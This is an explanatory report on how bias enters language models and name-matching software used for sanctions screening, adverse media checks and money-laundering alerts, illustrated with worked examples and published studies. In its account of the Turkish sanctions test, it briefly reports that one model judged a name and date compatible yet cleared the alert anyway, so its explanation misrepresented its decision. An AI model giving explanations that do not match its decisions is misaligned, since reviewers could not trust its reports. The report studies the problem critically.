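# Bias in Language Models Used for Risk and Compliance: How It Is Measured and Reduced

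## What language models do in risk and compliance, and how bias gets in

The law forbids banks, lenders and insurers to pay people under sanctions and requires them to watch for money laundering. They also want to know who will repay a loan or file an honest claim. Much of the evidence is text, such as names on a list, newspaper articles, payment references, medical reports and emails between staff, and software now does part of the first reading. Bias here means that the software treats groups of people unequally because of a name, a dialect, a nationality or a stereotype it learned from text.

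Firms use older and newer software side by side. Older systems compare spellings or use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, name or passage, so that similar items get similar numbers. For example, "cash deposit" and "paid in banknotes" have similar embeddings although they share no word. Newer systems use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to a prompt by writing or choosing an answer. One product may use an embedding search to find articles that might be relevant and an LLM to judge them.

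Finance researchers also use "bias" to mean errors that make a financial model look better than it is. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) list five of these in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*. One is look-ahead bias, where a test of a trading rule on old data is unreliable because the model already contains information about what happened next. These errors have little to do with whom a lender turns away, and they are not the subject here.

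### The tasks

Sanctions screening compares customers, and the parties to each payment, with government lists of people and companies that firms may not do business with. For example, a student called Ali Hassan might open an account when a list contains an Aly Hasan who is thirty years older. Traditional software compares the spellings and holds the account if they are close enough. An LLM can then compare the two dates of birth and draft a note telling the analyst that the match looks wrong.

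Adverse media screening is the search of news and public records for signs that a customer has links to crime. Suppose a bank is considering a building contractor as a customer and finds his name in a report of a bribery trial. The software must determine whether this is the same man and, if so, whether he was the defendant, a witness or the person who reported the bribe. Keyword searches are very poor at identifying his role, which is a large part of why banks use LLMs for this job.

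Banks monitor payments for signs of money laundering. Simple rules, such as a cash limit over a set number of days, trigger alerts that a customer or payment may need investigation, and there can be far more alerts than staff have time to study. A restaurant owner who deposits £9,500 in cash every Monday may well trigger one. An LLM can read the account history and the notes on earlier alerts, then recommend either passing the case to an investigator or clearing the alert as a false alarm, with no further investigation.

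In lending, language models process loan files. A self-employed plumber, for example, has no payslips, so he sends a year of bank statements and a letter about two payments he missed while ill. An LLM can extract his income, sort his spending into categories and summarize the letter in one line for the loan officer. Some systems go further and recommend whether to approve the loan.

Insurers also handle large volumes of documents. European insurers told their EU supervisor, EIOPA, that they use generative AI (models that produce text or images, including LLMs) to extract data from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports (EIOPA, 2026). For example, someone claiming for a neck injury after a collision might send in a physiotherapist's report and describe the accident over the phone. Software can compare the two accounts and score the claim for signs of fraud.

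Firms also monitor their own staff, and Mondaq, a legal news site, lists this among the uses of AI in finance. A trader might write to a friend at another bank, "not on here, ring my mobile", either to keep a conversation off the record or to discuss something personal. A model that screens such messages also handles ones written in slang, in dialect or in the writer's second language.

### One record, from text to decision

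Samira Haddad, a fictional customer, runs a catering business in Birmingham. She was born in Beirut, deposits her cash takings twice a week and sends £900 a month to her parents in Lebanon, usually with a reference such as "Mama hospital". Her account triggers an alert under a rule for cash deposits followed by transfers abroad.

The system gives the model a text version of her record, including her name, place of birth, occupation, six months of payments with their references, and any earlier alerts. Somebody at the firm or its supplier chose those fields. If a false alarm from last year is still on file, the text includes it too, which can make this year's alert look more serious.

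The system then produces a score. An older system computes an embedding of the text and feeds it, along with figures such as Samira's monthly cash total, into a statistical model that outputs a number from 0 to 100. A firm using an LLM can ask it for such a number directly. It can also ask the LLM to answer "escalate" or "clear" and use the probability the model assigns to "escalate" as the score. Suppose Samira's score is 74.

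The firm has set its threshold, the score above which a person reviews a case, at 70, so her case joins the queue. If she had scored 69, nobody would have reviewed it. For everyone below the threshold, the software has in effect decided alone, whatever the firm's policy on human oversight. The threshold can depend as much on staffing as on any theory of risk. A firm that gets 1,000 alerts a day and has time to review 100 may simply choose the threshold that leaves 100.

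An analyst then opens the case, with the model's summary at the top of the screen. The summary could fairly describe the same record as "regular transfers to a high-risk country, source of cash unclear" or as "monthly support for parents, cash in line with a catering business", but an analyst with a long queue will form a different first impression from each. She can clear the alert, ask Samira for invoices, or send the case to a colleague who may restrict the account and report it to the authorities.

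Samira is innocent, so the alert on her is a false positive, which is an innocent case that the system flags. A false negative is a true case that the system misses, and it affects different people than a false positive does.

| Task | Who pays for a false positive | Who pays for a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions screening | The customer whose payment or account stalls | The public that the sanctions should protect; the firm, in fines |
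| Adverse media screening | The applicant whom a bank turns away over somebody else's crime | Later victims; the firm, in fines and reputation |
| Money-laundering alerts | The customer, in delay, questions and perhaps a closed account | Victims of the crime behind the money; the firm, in fines |
| Loan files | The applicant who would have repaid; the lender, in lost interest | The lender; the borrower, with a debt too large to carry |
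| Insurance claims | The honest claimant who waits or gets nothing | The insurer, and other policyholders through their premiums |
| Staff messages | The employee under investigation | Clients and markets; the firm, in fines |

In most rows of the table, the firm sets the threshold and bears much of the loss from misses, while most of the harm from a false alarm falls on someone outside the firm. Half an hour of an analyst's time costs far less than a fine, so firms have a reason to set thresholds low. A low threshold does the most harm to whichever group of innocent people tends to score high. Lending is something of an exception, because a lender that refuses a good borrower loses the interest.

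### Protected characteristics, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait such as race, sex, religion or age on which the law restricts different treatment. Even if Samira's file doesn't mention her ethnicity or religion, her name, her birthplace, the destination of her transfers and the word "Mama" all hint at them. A detail that reveals a protected characteristic without stating it is called a proxy, and ordinary text contains many of them. In *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) treat the names Julie and John, like the words "grandmother" and "boy", as terms that mark a person as belonging to a group.

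Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in US law) means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A bank could be accused of this if Samira's score is higher because her name is Arabic and the bank treats her worse as a result. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact in US law) means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. A rule that adds ten points for regular transfers abroad doesn't mention any group, but migrants send more money abroad than other people, so they get more of the points. The bank would have to justify the rule by showing what it achieves.

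A reviewer can read a written rule to see how it sets a score. When an LLM produces a risk score of 74 from a page of text, there is no line of code showing that the person's name added four points, and the reasons the model gives afterwards are not a reliable record of what affected the score. Reviewers have to test for the name's effect by experiment, for example by changing only the name to Susan Harris and running the record again.

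### How bias gets in

*A literature review on bias in supervised machine learning*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, covers academic work on models that learn from past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that did or did not default. It identifies the data as the main potential source of bias, since data can reflect past decisions, the historical exclusion of some groups, and faulty sampling. Bias can also come from choices made in building the model, such as which variables to include, and from how people use the results. Li and colleagues also list labels and sampling as sources, and add two that are specific to language models. Embeddings can carry unwanted associations, and training can amplify bias already in the text. An LLM may therefore be biased before a bank gives it any customer data.

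**Associations in training text.** A language model learns by predicting words from the words around them, so it links words that often appear together in its training text. If a nationality appears in the English-language press mostly in stories about fraud, linking the two helps the model predict the next word, but the link is useless as evidence about Samira. Li and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which answered a question about a doctor's gender with "masculine" and one about a nurse's with "female". Those answers are not a fair guide to today's models, but a link can still shift a score by a few points after cruder signs of bias have disappeared from a model's prose. For this reason, the FCA has run tests on embeddings themselves.

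A model can amplify a bias in its training data without anyone intending it. Suppose 60% of the training examples that mention a group are correctly labelled "suspicious", and the model has no other information to use. If it always picks the most likely label, it will label 100% of the cases that mention the group "suspicious".

**Uneven coverage of languages and scripts.** Web text contains far more English than Amharic or Pashto, so a model trained on it can be expected to make more mistakes in those languages. One Arabic name can also have many Latin spellings (Mohammed, Muhammad, Mohamed), and software that compares only the letters can't reliably tell which spellings are the same name. When a customer comes from a country with a small press, adverse media screening may miss a fraud conviction. It may also find an arrest that made international news but miss the acquittal because only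 a local paper reported it.

**Labels from past investigations.** Some models learn from labels attached to past cases, such as "launderer" or "legitimate". EIOPA describes most of the AI systems insurers used before LLMs as models trained on pre-labelled data. The labels record only what investigators found, so they leave out offenders in places investigators didn't look.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each contain 20 offenders. Investigators examine a random 10% of group A and a random 30% of group B, and recognise every offender they examine.

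| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders | 20 | 20 |
| People examined | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Offenders found (expected) | 2 | 6 |
| Offenders missed (expected) | 18 | 14 |
| Innocent people examined (expected) | 998 | 2,994 |
| Offenders found, per 10,000 people | 2 | 6 |
| Offenders found, per 1,000 people examined | 2 | 2 |

A model trained on the whole file, with everyone the investigators caught labeled "offender" and everyone else labeled "not an offender", learns a rate of 0.02% for group A and 0.06% for group B, a threefold difference in risk that does not exist. The error comes from the "not an offender" label, which includes people nobody examined. In group A, 9,000 people were never examined, and the 18 offenders among them are all labeled "not an offender".

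The last row suggests a remedy, which is to train only on people the investigators examined. The rate is then 2 in 1,000 for both groups. This works because the investigators in the example chose at random within each group. Real investigators follow alerts, tips and hunches, so the people they examine may be quite unlike the people they don't. Chance also matters because there are so few offenders. The figures of 2 and 6 are averages, and about one time in eight the investigators would find nobody in group A, leaving the model with no evidence of any risk there.

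The error can also reinforce itself. Suppose the firm can carry out 4,000 examinations next year and divides them in proportion to the learned risk, one to three. Group A gets 1,000 and group B gets 3,000. Investigators again expect to catch 2 offenders in A and 6 in B, so the new data appear to confirm the model, even though the rate is 2 per 1,000 examinations in both groups. If the firm instead examines only group B, which has the higher score, it expects to catch 8 offenders there and none in A. The total is still 8, but every innocent person examined now belongs to group B.

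An LLM straight from its supplier has not been trained on these labels. They reach it when the firm retrains it on its own past cases (fine-tuning) or when a search tool adds old case notes to the prompt. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 21% of the European insurers surveyed fine-tune models on internal data and 38% use a retrieval method that adds the firm's own material to the prompt. Some, but not all, of that material could be past decisions.

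Deleting the group column from the file does not help much if proxies for it, such as surnames, stay in. The model in the example would learn that certain surnames go with the label "offender" three times as often, and would reproduce the difference between groups from those. Postcodes also act as proxies, and the grammar of a letter can too. Removing every proxy is not a good option either, because the same details can be legitimate evidence. A transfer to a particular country may reveal where Samira's parents live and also be part of a real laundering pattern. People usually disagree about how much of a proxy's weight reflects evidence and how much reflects group membership.

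Even when a system applies the same threshold to everyone, it can wrongly flag people in one group far more often than in another. Suppose innocent customers score 50 on average in one group and 55 in another, perhaps because more people in the second group handle cash or have short credit records. If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, a threshold of 70 flags about 228 of every 10,000 innocent people in the first group and about 668 in the second. The five-point difference in averages almost triples the false alarms because the threshold is far out in the tail of the curve, where a small shift in the average greatly changes the proportion of people flagged.

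### How far firms have got

Surveys by regulators and research centres consistently find that AI is now common in finance. Most of their figures cover all types of AI, so they are less useful for understanding the use of LLMs in these six tasks.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) has the best breakdown by task. The report draws on a survey of 352 financial firms worldwide, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026.

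| Use of AI | Pilot stage or beyond | Fully deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 57% | 29% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 54% | 26% |
| Money-laundering and customer checks | 52% | 24% |
| Claims management | about 25% | 7% |

The claims figure is low partly because the sample mixes insurers with banks, payment companies and others. Participation was voluntary, so keen adopters may be over-represented. Many of these systems probably don't use an LLM to produce the score. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists fraud scoring, credit underwriting and the detection of unusual payments as typical uses of "classical" machine learning, which learns from labelled past cases. About 75% of the firms were actively using classical machine learning and 71% were using generative AI, but much of the generative AI use will be help with software, documents and customer questions.

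The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), in October 2026. Of the 196 firms covered, 86% use AI, and generative AI makes up 56% of the systems they reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Two years earlier, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs) made up 17% of use cases, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two surveys use different categories and cover different firms, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the share almost certainly rose. Most of the growth was outside compliance. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that operations and IT account for about 31% of systems and no other area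 accounts for more than 11%.

The UK survey shows fairly clearly that firms use agents more to support decisions than to make them. It asked 105 of the firms about agents, which are systems that work towards a goal in several steps and can use other software on the way. DIGIT reports that 80% use agents to support decisions, 46% have agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, and 22% have agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% have given an agent broad autonomy. For each sensitive activity in the survey, such as approving outcomes for customers, no more than 9% use agents or expect to within a year.

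Those numbers are only partly reassuring. An agent that closes low-scoring alerts "within fixed rules" would count toward the 46%, even though it decides those customers' cases alone. Decisions can also be automated without an agent. According to Mondaq, more than half of AI use cases in UK finance already involved some automated decision-making in the 2024 survey. About 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning they were designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous cases.

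European insurers are more cautious still. EIOPA's survey of 347 of them, published in February 2026, found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, but most were still testing concepts, and 64% of the uses were internal tools. DLA Piper counts only 84 agents among 957 use cases, with wider use in claims, underwriting and fraud detection expected in three to five years. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) interprets the same results as showing that a "human in the loop" remains a core principle. By contrast, *Agents of Change* (techUK, 2026) describes live generative and agentic systems in fraud, financial crime and insurance. Its examples show that such systems exist, but not how common they are, because they were submitted by the trade body's own members.

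Many of the firms could not easily tell whether their systems are biased. Wraight reported that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rate as highly material, and that only 24% of firms claim deep knowledge of the AI they buy, compared with 77% for the AI they build. Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that about two-thirds of financial firms do not monitor their AI for bias.

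## Matching customers' names against sanctions lists

Sanctions screening can treat people unequally in two ways. The software may miss listed people whose names come from a particular language, or repeatedly stop innocent people who share a name with someone on a list. A firm that fixes the first problem by accepting looser matches makes the second worse, and the extra false alarms fall mainly on people whose names resemble those on the list.

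### From a name to an alert

Suppose a sanctions list includes someone named Abd al-Rahman, and a bank in Istanbul has a customer named Abdurrahman. Both are spellings of the same Arabic name. A real system compares full names, but the first name is enough to show the steps.

The software first normalises both names by converting capitals to small letters and removing accents, hyphens and, in some systems, spaces. In this example, the results are "abdalrahman" and "abdurrahman". Even this step depends on the language. Turkish has a dotted and a dotless i, each with its own capital, so software built for English can choose the wrong small letter when it converts a Turkish name from capitals.

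If the two names are in different scripts, the software also has to convert one of them. Written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so anyone who writes an Arabic name in Latin letters has to add them, and people in Cairo, Algiers and Istanbul add different ones. Morgan Lewis' *Conducting Effective Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Diligence on Non-Latin-Based Entities* (2023) cites a count of at least 112 spellings of Moammar Qaddafi, the name of the former Libyan leader. The software could skip the conversion if the list entry included the name in its original script, but Morgan Lewis notes that the US Treasury's search tool for its lists often omits this. People also change their names when they emigrate. *More than a Technical Problem*, by OpenSanctions, which runs an open database of sanctioned people, gives the example of a man listed in different records as Mohammed Al-Fulan,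 Mo Alfolan and Mike Fuller.

The software then calculates how similar the names are. One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one name into the other. Turning "abdalrahman" into "abdurrahman" takes two edits, because the second "a" becomes "u" and the "l" becomes "r". To get a score, the software can divide the number of edits by the length of the longer name, here 11 letters, and subtract the result from one. That gives 1 − 2/11 ≈ 0.82, or 82 out of 100.

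The system raises an alert if the score reaches the threshold. The table compares four customers with the list entry "Abd al-Rahman".

| Customer's name | Same name? | Edits | Score | Threshold 85 | Threshold 80 | Threshold 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdul Rahman | Yes | 1 | 91 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Abdurrahman | Yes | 2 | 82 | – | Alert | Alert |
| Abdurahmon | Yes | 3 | 73 | – | – | Alert |
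| Abd al-Rahim | No | 3 | 73 | – | – | Alert |

With a threshold of 85, the bank misses Abdurrahman, but at 80 it catches him. At 70 it also catches a man who uses the Uzbek spelling Abdurahmon, but it stops everybody called Abd al-Rahim, which is a different name. No threshold can separate Abdurahmon from Abd al-Rahim, because they have the same score. Small technical choices also change the score. If the software keeps the spaces, "abd al rahman" and "abdurrahman" are four edits apart over 13 characters, and the score drops to 69, below all three thresholds.

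Other common measures give more weight to the start of a name, or compare names word by word in any order, but they have the same trade-off. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested four such methods at thresholds from 80 to 95. As the threshold rose, a larger share of the matches they returned was correct, but the methods found far fewer of the true matches.

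A first-level analyst then clears the alert or passes it to an investigator. Firms now hope to give this job to LLMs.

### A test with Turkish names

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tests both the search that raises alerts and the review that clears them. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, pre-registered the experiment by writing down the hypotheses and statistical tests before running any model on the study data.

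The watch list had 7,103 entries, covering the people on the UK and EU sanctions lists who had a recorded date of birth and at least one name in Latin letters. Huyut generated 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, under the various forms of their names that a Turkish bank might see. The other 11,000 were not on the list. Some were namesakes of listed people born at least five years earlier or later, some had a listed person's date of birth but a similar-looking surname, and the rest were a general population with random birth dates.

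The first version of the search used fuzzy matching, which compares spellings and accepts inexact matches, with a threshold of 85. The second version added name embeddings from a model that can compare names across scripts. Each row of the table covers 200 listed people.

| Form of the listed person's name | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
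| Alias | 100% | 100% |
| Parts reordered or missing | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69.0% | 74.0% |

Fuzzy matching missed 62 of the 200 people with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, and embeddings recovered only 10 of them. Embeddings did better with names originally written in Cyrillic, recovering 11 of the 19 that fuzzy matching had missed. Huyut points out that the list entries for these names often include the original Cyrillic, so the embedding has more to compare.

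These misses are the largest in the system, and no later step can correct them. A bank could easily overlook the problem because fuzzy matching found 93.1% of listed people overall.

Listed people benefit from being missed. But if the bank lowers the threshold to find the missing 31%, it will also stop more innocent customers with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, who vastly outnumber the sanctioned ones.

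### Letting a model clear the alerts

For the second stage, Huyut used three open-weight models, which a bank can download and run on its own computers. For each alert, a model received the customer's details, the list entry and a 291-word policy. It could dismiss the alert only on clear evidence that the customer was somebody else. Either the date of birth had to conflict with every date on the entry, or the name had to be different, not just spelled differently. Small date discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts, and a difference in nationality was not enough.

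For comparison, a simple rule cleared alerts with a conflicting date and forwarded all the others. The results below are for alerts from fuzzy matching alone.

| Method | Innocent customers passed on, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared, original result | Listed people wrongly cleared, without the faulty cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
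| qwen3.8-flash-next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| gemma-4-31b | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Without first-level review, investigators would have received 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000. The date rule removed most of those, and the models cut the remainder by 31% to 98%, mainly by comparing the names. The rule can't clear a customer who has the same date of birth as a listed person and a similar surname, but a model can recognise that the surname is different.

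Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if the data could rule out a miss rate 2 percentage points or more above the rule's. All three models passed. But the rule had missed some listed people, which should have been impossible because none of them should have had a conflicting date.

The cause was a bug in the program that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. If the new day was 0 or above 28, it used the 18th instead, so a birth date on the 30th could move to the 18th. Under the policy, that is a real conflict. The rule correctly cleared such customers, but the answer key counted them as misses. The models passed nearly all of them on, against the policy, and the answer key counted this as correct. Without the 21 affected customers, the rule had no misses, and none of the models met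 the safety margin.

The models made different mistakes. In 18 of its 21 misses, deepseek-v4.1-flash reported a date conflict, nearly always over a small discrepancy that the policy allowed. In 11 of its 17 misses, gemma-4-31b classed a variant of the name, such as one with its parts reordered, as a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, qwen3.8-flash-next assessed the name and date as compatible but still cleared the alert, so the error could not be found by reading its explanation alone.

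The models got the date status right in about 98% of alerts, which isn't good enough for a step that can let a sanctioned person through. Huyut therefore recommends leaving the dates to ordinary code, which compares them without error. The model would judge only the name, and a human reviewer would check any doubtful name. Huyut did not test this combination. An automatic check could also catch decisions that contradict the model's assessment.

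Huyut also advises firms to draw their sample for human review from the alerts that a model clears. Firms naturally look at the alerts it passes on, but the dangerous mistakes are among the ones it clears. Reviewing cleared alerts also matters for the EU's coming requirement of meaningful human intervention in some automated decisions.

The experiment is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often they would make them in a real bank. The customers were synthetic, and the general population was far too small relative to the watch list to give realistic alert rates. The models were mid-sized and ran with their reasoning switched off, so stronger models may do better.

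### Real records and other scripts

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested matching on real records. The dataset contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, each labeled by whether both records describe the same person, company or other entity. Professional analysts judged about two-thirds of the pairs, and the other labels followed automatically from those judgments.

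The rule-based matcher in the test found 99.4% of the true matches but also accepted about 62% of the non-matches. The non-matches were hard cases because an earlier filter had already removed records with nothing in common. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found 99.1% of the true matches and accepted only about 4% of the non-matches. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model from Anthropic, accepted fewer than 3% of the non-matches but missed about 8% of the true matches, so a bank that chose it for its low false-alarm rate would let more listed people through than with either of the other two.

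The rule tends to harm namesakes by treating different people with the same name as a match. For example, it gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on the same Pakistani list, even though they have different fathers, different identity numbers and addresses in different cities. The LLMs' mistakes were mostly missed matches, either because the names were in different scripts or because a date or identity number was slightly off. deepseek-v4.1-flash also missed matches for the second reason in the Turkish test.

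High overall accuracy is weak evidence that a model handles all names well. Only 3.83% of the pairs compare a record in Latin script with one in another script, so a model that got all of those wrong could still be correct on about 96% of the pairs. Smith and colleagues do not report results by name origin.

A test by Allen and Hatfield of the US Federal Reserve leaves a similar gap in the evidence. LLMs produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matching method and found 11% more matches, but the test used only company names and street addresses from ten Western countries. It left out personal names because the US lists contain so many phonetic transliterations of them, and those are the names most likely to cause trouble.

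Because the LLMs took almost half a second per comparison, Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for uncertain cases and rejecting any pair with a fuzzy score below 45. This could carry the bias of fuzzy matching into the new system, since a listed person's name with an unusual spelling could score below 45 and be rejected before the LLM checks it.

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of changing only the script in which names are written. They collected 601 pairs of names that belong to the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and matched each with a pair from different people. They asked models whether the two names in each pair referred to one person, with the names written either in Latin letters or in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi.

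The researchers studied Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, most closely. When the question was in Marathi, it recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 98% of the non-matching pairs in both scripts. On a smaller set of names in Malayalam, a south Indian language with its own script, it recognised 5.3% of the matching pairs in that script and 48.8% when the same names were in Latin letters.

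The model's internal scores distinguished matching from non-matching pairs better than its answers did. It answers "yes" when its score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no". In Devanagari that almost never happened, but matching pairs still usually scored closer to "yes" than non-matching ones. In a test on 120 people, Gopal and colleagues lowered the cut-off for answering "yes". The share of matching pairs that the model accepted rose from 5.8% to 80.8%, while the share of non-matching pairs that it accepted rose from 0.8% to 5.0%. For a bank, that would mean 50 false matches instead of 8 for every 1,000 comparisons with the wrong person.

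To find out how much of the failure came from the misplaced threshold, Gopal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the right answer from the numbers the model computes before it answers (its hidden state). Averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, the probe was right 93.3% of the time and the model 52.5%. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy to 87.9%, closing 87% of its gap with the probe. That percentage does not apply to the gap between Latin and Devanagari, part of which is a real loss of ability, since the model was also slightly worse at ranking pairs in Devanagari.

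A different model can have the opposite bias. Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, recognised 91.8% of the matching pairs in Devanagari but also accepted about 75% of the non-matching ones. If a bank replaced the first model with this one, it could miss fewer sanctioned people with Indian names but wrongly stop many more customers with such names.

Using the familiar Latin spelling of a name reliably helped. Automatically converting names into Latin letters did not, and it produced that exact spelling for fewer than 5% of names. Gopal and colleagues also tried adding a correction to the model's hidden states. This raised recognition of names in Devanagari from 6.5% to 33.5%, but it also helped with names in Latin script, and in the Marathi test the gap between the scripts grew by 1.9 points.

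The results probably overstate the danger for sanctions screening. Recognising a pseudonym takes knowledge about the person that is often not needed to recognise another spelling. Qwen2.5-7B also recognised 29% to 35% of the matching pairs when one name was in Devanagari and the other in Latin letters, nearly as many as when both were in Latin letters. Mixed-script pairs are closer to what happens when an Indian bank searches a foreign list.

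### Innocent people with common names

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to a Nissan dealership in the United States to buy a car. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the country's largest credit reporting agencies. The report carried an alert that Ramirez's name matched the Treasury's sanctions list. The salesman told him he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it instead. Ramirez later cancelled a family holiday abroad because he feared what the alert might lead to.

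The alert came from name-matching software, not a learned model. The software compared only first and last names and accepted similar spellings, such as "Cortez" for "Cortes", according to the appeals court opinion that TransUnion (2020) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court. The credit report gave Ramirez's year of birth as 1976 and showed that one of the two listed men was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. The salesman could have used these dates to dismiss the match, but he refused to look into it.

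The company had already lost a similar case to a customer named Sandra Cortez. It then began requiring exact matches of first and last names, which cut its false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%, although it is unclear from the opinion what the rate is a percentage of. Exact name matching can't help somebody like Ramirez, whose first and last names are on the list, but checking the date of birth can. The company could not show that any of the alerts it had sold were correct.

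Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them about $60 million, which the appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in June 2021 by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. According to the court's own summary, which the law firm Severson & Werson reprints, only 1,853 of the group could seek damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to outside businesses. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files but could not show a concrete harm. The court ruled on who may sue and did not endorse name-only matching.

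LLMs can distinguish namesakes using customer details that older software can't use. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a system in which one model judges whether two records match and a second looks for reasons to doubt the decision. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, the older matcher scored two Austrian records as almost identical, at 0.97. The LLM found that one man was a deputy councillor in the village of Schlins and the other in Schruns.

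The extra text can introduce bias of its own. OpenSanctions warns that a bank's internal notes on customers are full of opinions, which a model may amplify. As an example, OpenSanctions cites the leaked file that the private bank Coutts kept on the politician Nigel Farage, which mixed personal judgments with financial facts.

Name-only matching probably harms some groups more than others. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's opinion *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) cites census research showing that 26 surnames cover a quarter of Hispanic people in the United States, while it takes 319 to cover a quarter of non-Hispanic white people. The bureau concluded that Hispanic, Asian and Black people are likely to face more mistaken matches. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67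 Interpretive Rules Policy Statements* (2025).

The make-up of the list also affects which customers get false alerts. Allen and Hatfield report that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common languages of origin on the US lists. Suppose each list entry from a customer's own naming tradition has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alert on that customer. If the list has 100 such entries, the customer has about a 1% chance of at least one false alert. If it has 3,000, the chance is about 26%, even with the same software and threshold.

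It is unclear how large the difference is in practice, because none of these sources gives a false-alert rate by name origin among a bank's real customers. The CFPB inferred the higher risk from surnames and did not count false alerts. Huyut and Smith and colleagues counted errors but did not break down false alerts by name origin, and the appeals court's figures for TransUnion have no such breakdown either. Banks have much of the data needed to calculate the rate for each name origin, because they hold customers' names and records of the alerts their analysts cleared.

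## Reading news, bank statements and messages for signs of risk

A customer who passes the sanctions check may still appear in a news story about fraud or receive money that the bank can't explain. To detect these signs of risk, software has to find relevant text, link it to the right person, classify it, and combine the results into a score. A person's name, nationality or dialect can affect the results of these steps.

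### Searching the news for a name

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an open-source program that does all of this for news searches. Suppose a bank runs it on Samira Haddad, the caterer in Birmingham. The program searches Google for her name and keeps the first ten results. It downloads the pages, cuts the text into overlapping passages and computes an embedding of each one to find the passages most relevant to a question.

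An LLM then gives each page three scores from 0 to 1. They measure how confident the LLM is that the page describes a person named Samira Haddad, how negative the description is, and how risky the reported activity is. The program averages each score over all the pages. Finally, the LLM reviews the scores and its reasons for them, and rates the risk of doing business with her from 0 to 1.

The search covers only English-language sources, so it could miss a fraud conviction that only Arabic newspapers reported. Innocent customers are more at risk in the next step, when the program links pages to a person, because the first question is only about the name. If a court in Sydney convicted another Samira Haddad of fraud, an article about the trial would correctly score near 1 because it describes a person with that name. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the program may confuse people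 who share a name, even when the bank adds details such as a date of birth.

Pages about someone else with the same name especially distort the scores of people with little written about them. Suppose two of the ten pages are about the caterer and eight are about the fraudster. If the fraud pages score 0.9 for negativity and the others score 0, the average is 0.72. A well-known professor with the same name might have nine pages about her and one about the fraudster, for an average of 0.09. The LLM may detect the mix-up when it makes its final rating, but this isn't guaranteed.

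Chernakov and colleagues tested the program with three LLMs on four groups of people. The table gives the average final score.

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean" names | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Current and former holders of public office | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

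The averages rise in the right order, but the test was probably easier than real screening. The clean names belong to computer scientists who publish a lot, so most pages about each name are likely to be about the right person. A search for a caterer's name could return more pages about other people who share it.

Chernakov and colleagues did not report results by nationality, name origin or any other group, and the averages don't show whether scores differed between groups. Gemini's average of 0.028 for clean names could come from one person in fifty scoring 0.9 and everyone else scoring 0.01. Those high scorers could all have Arabic names without changing the average.

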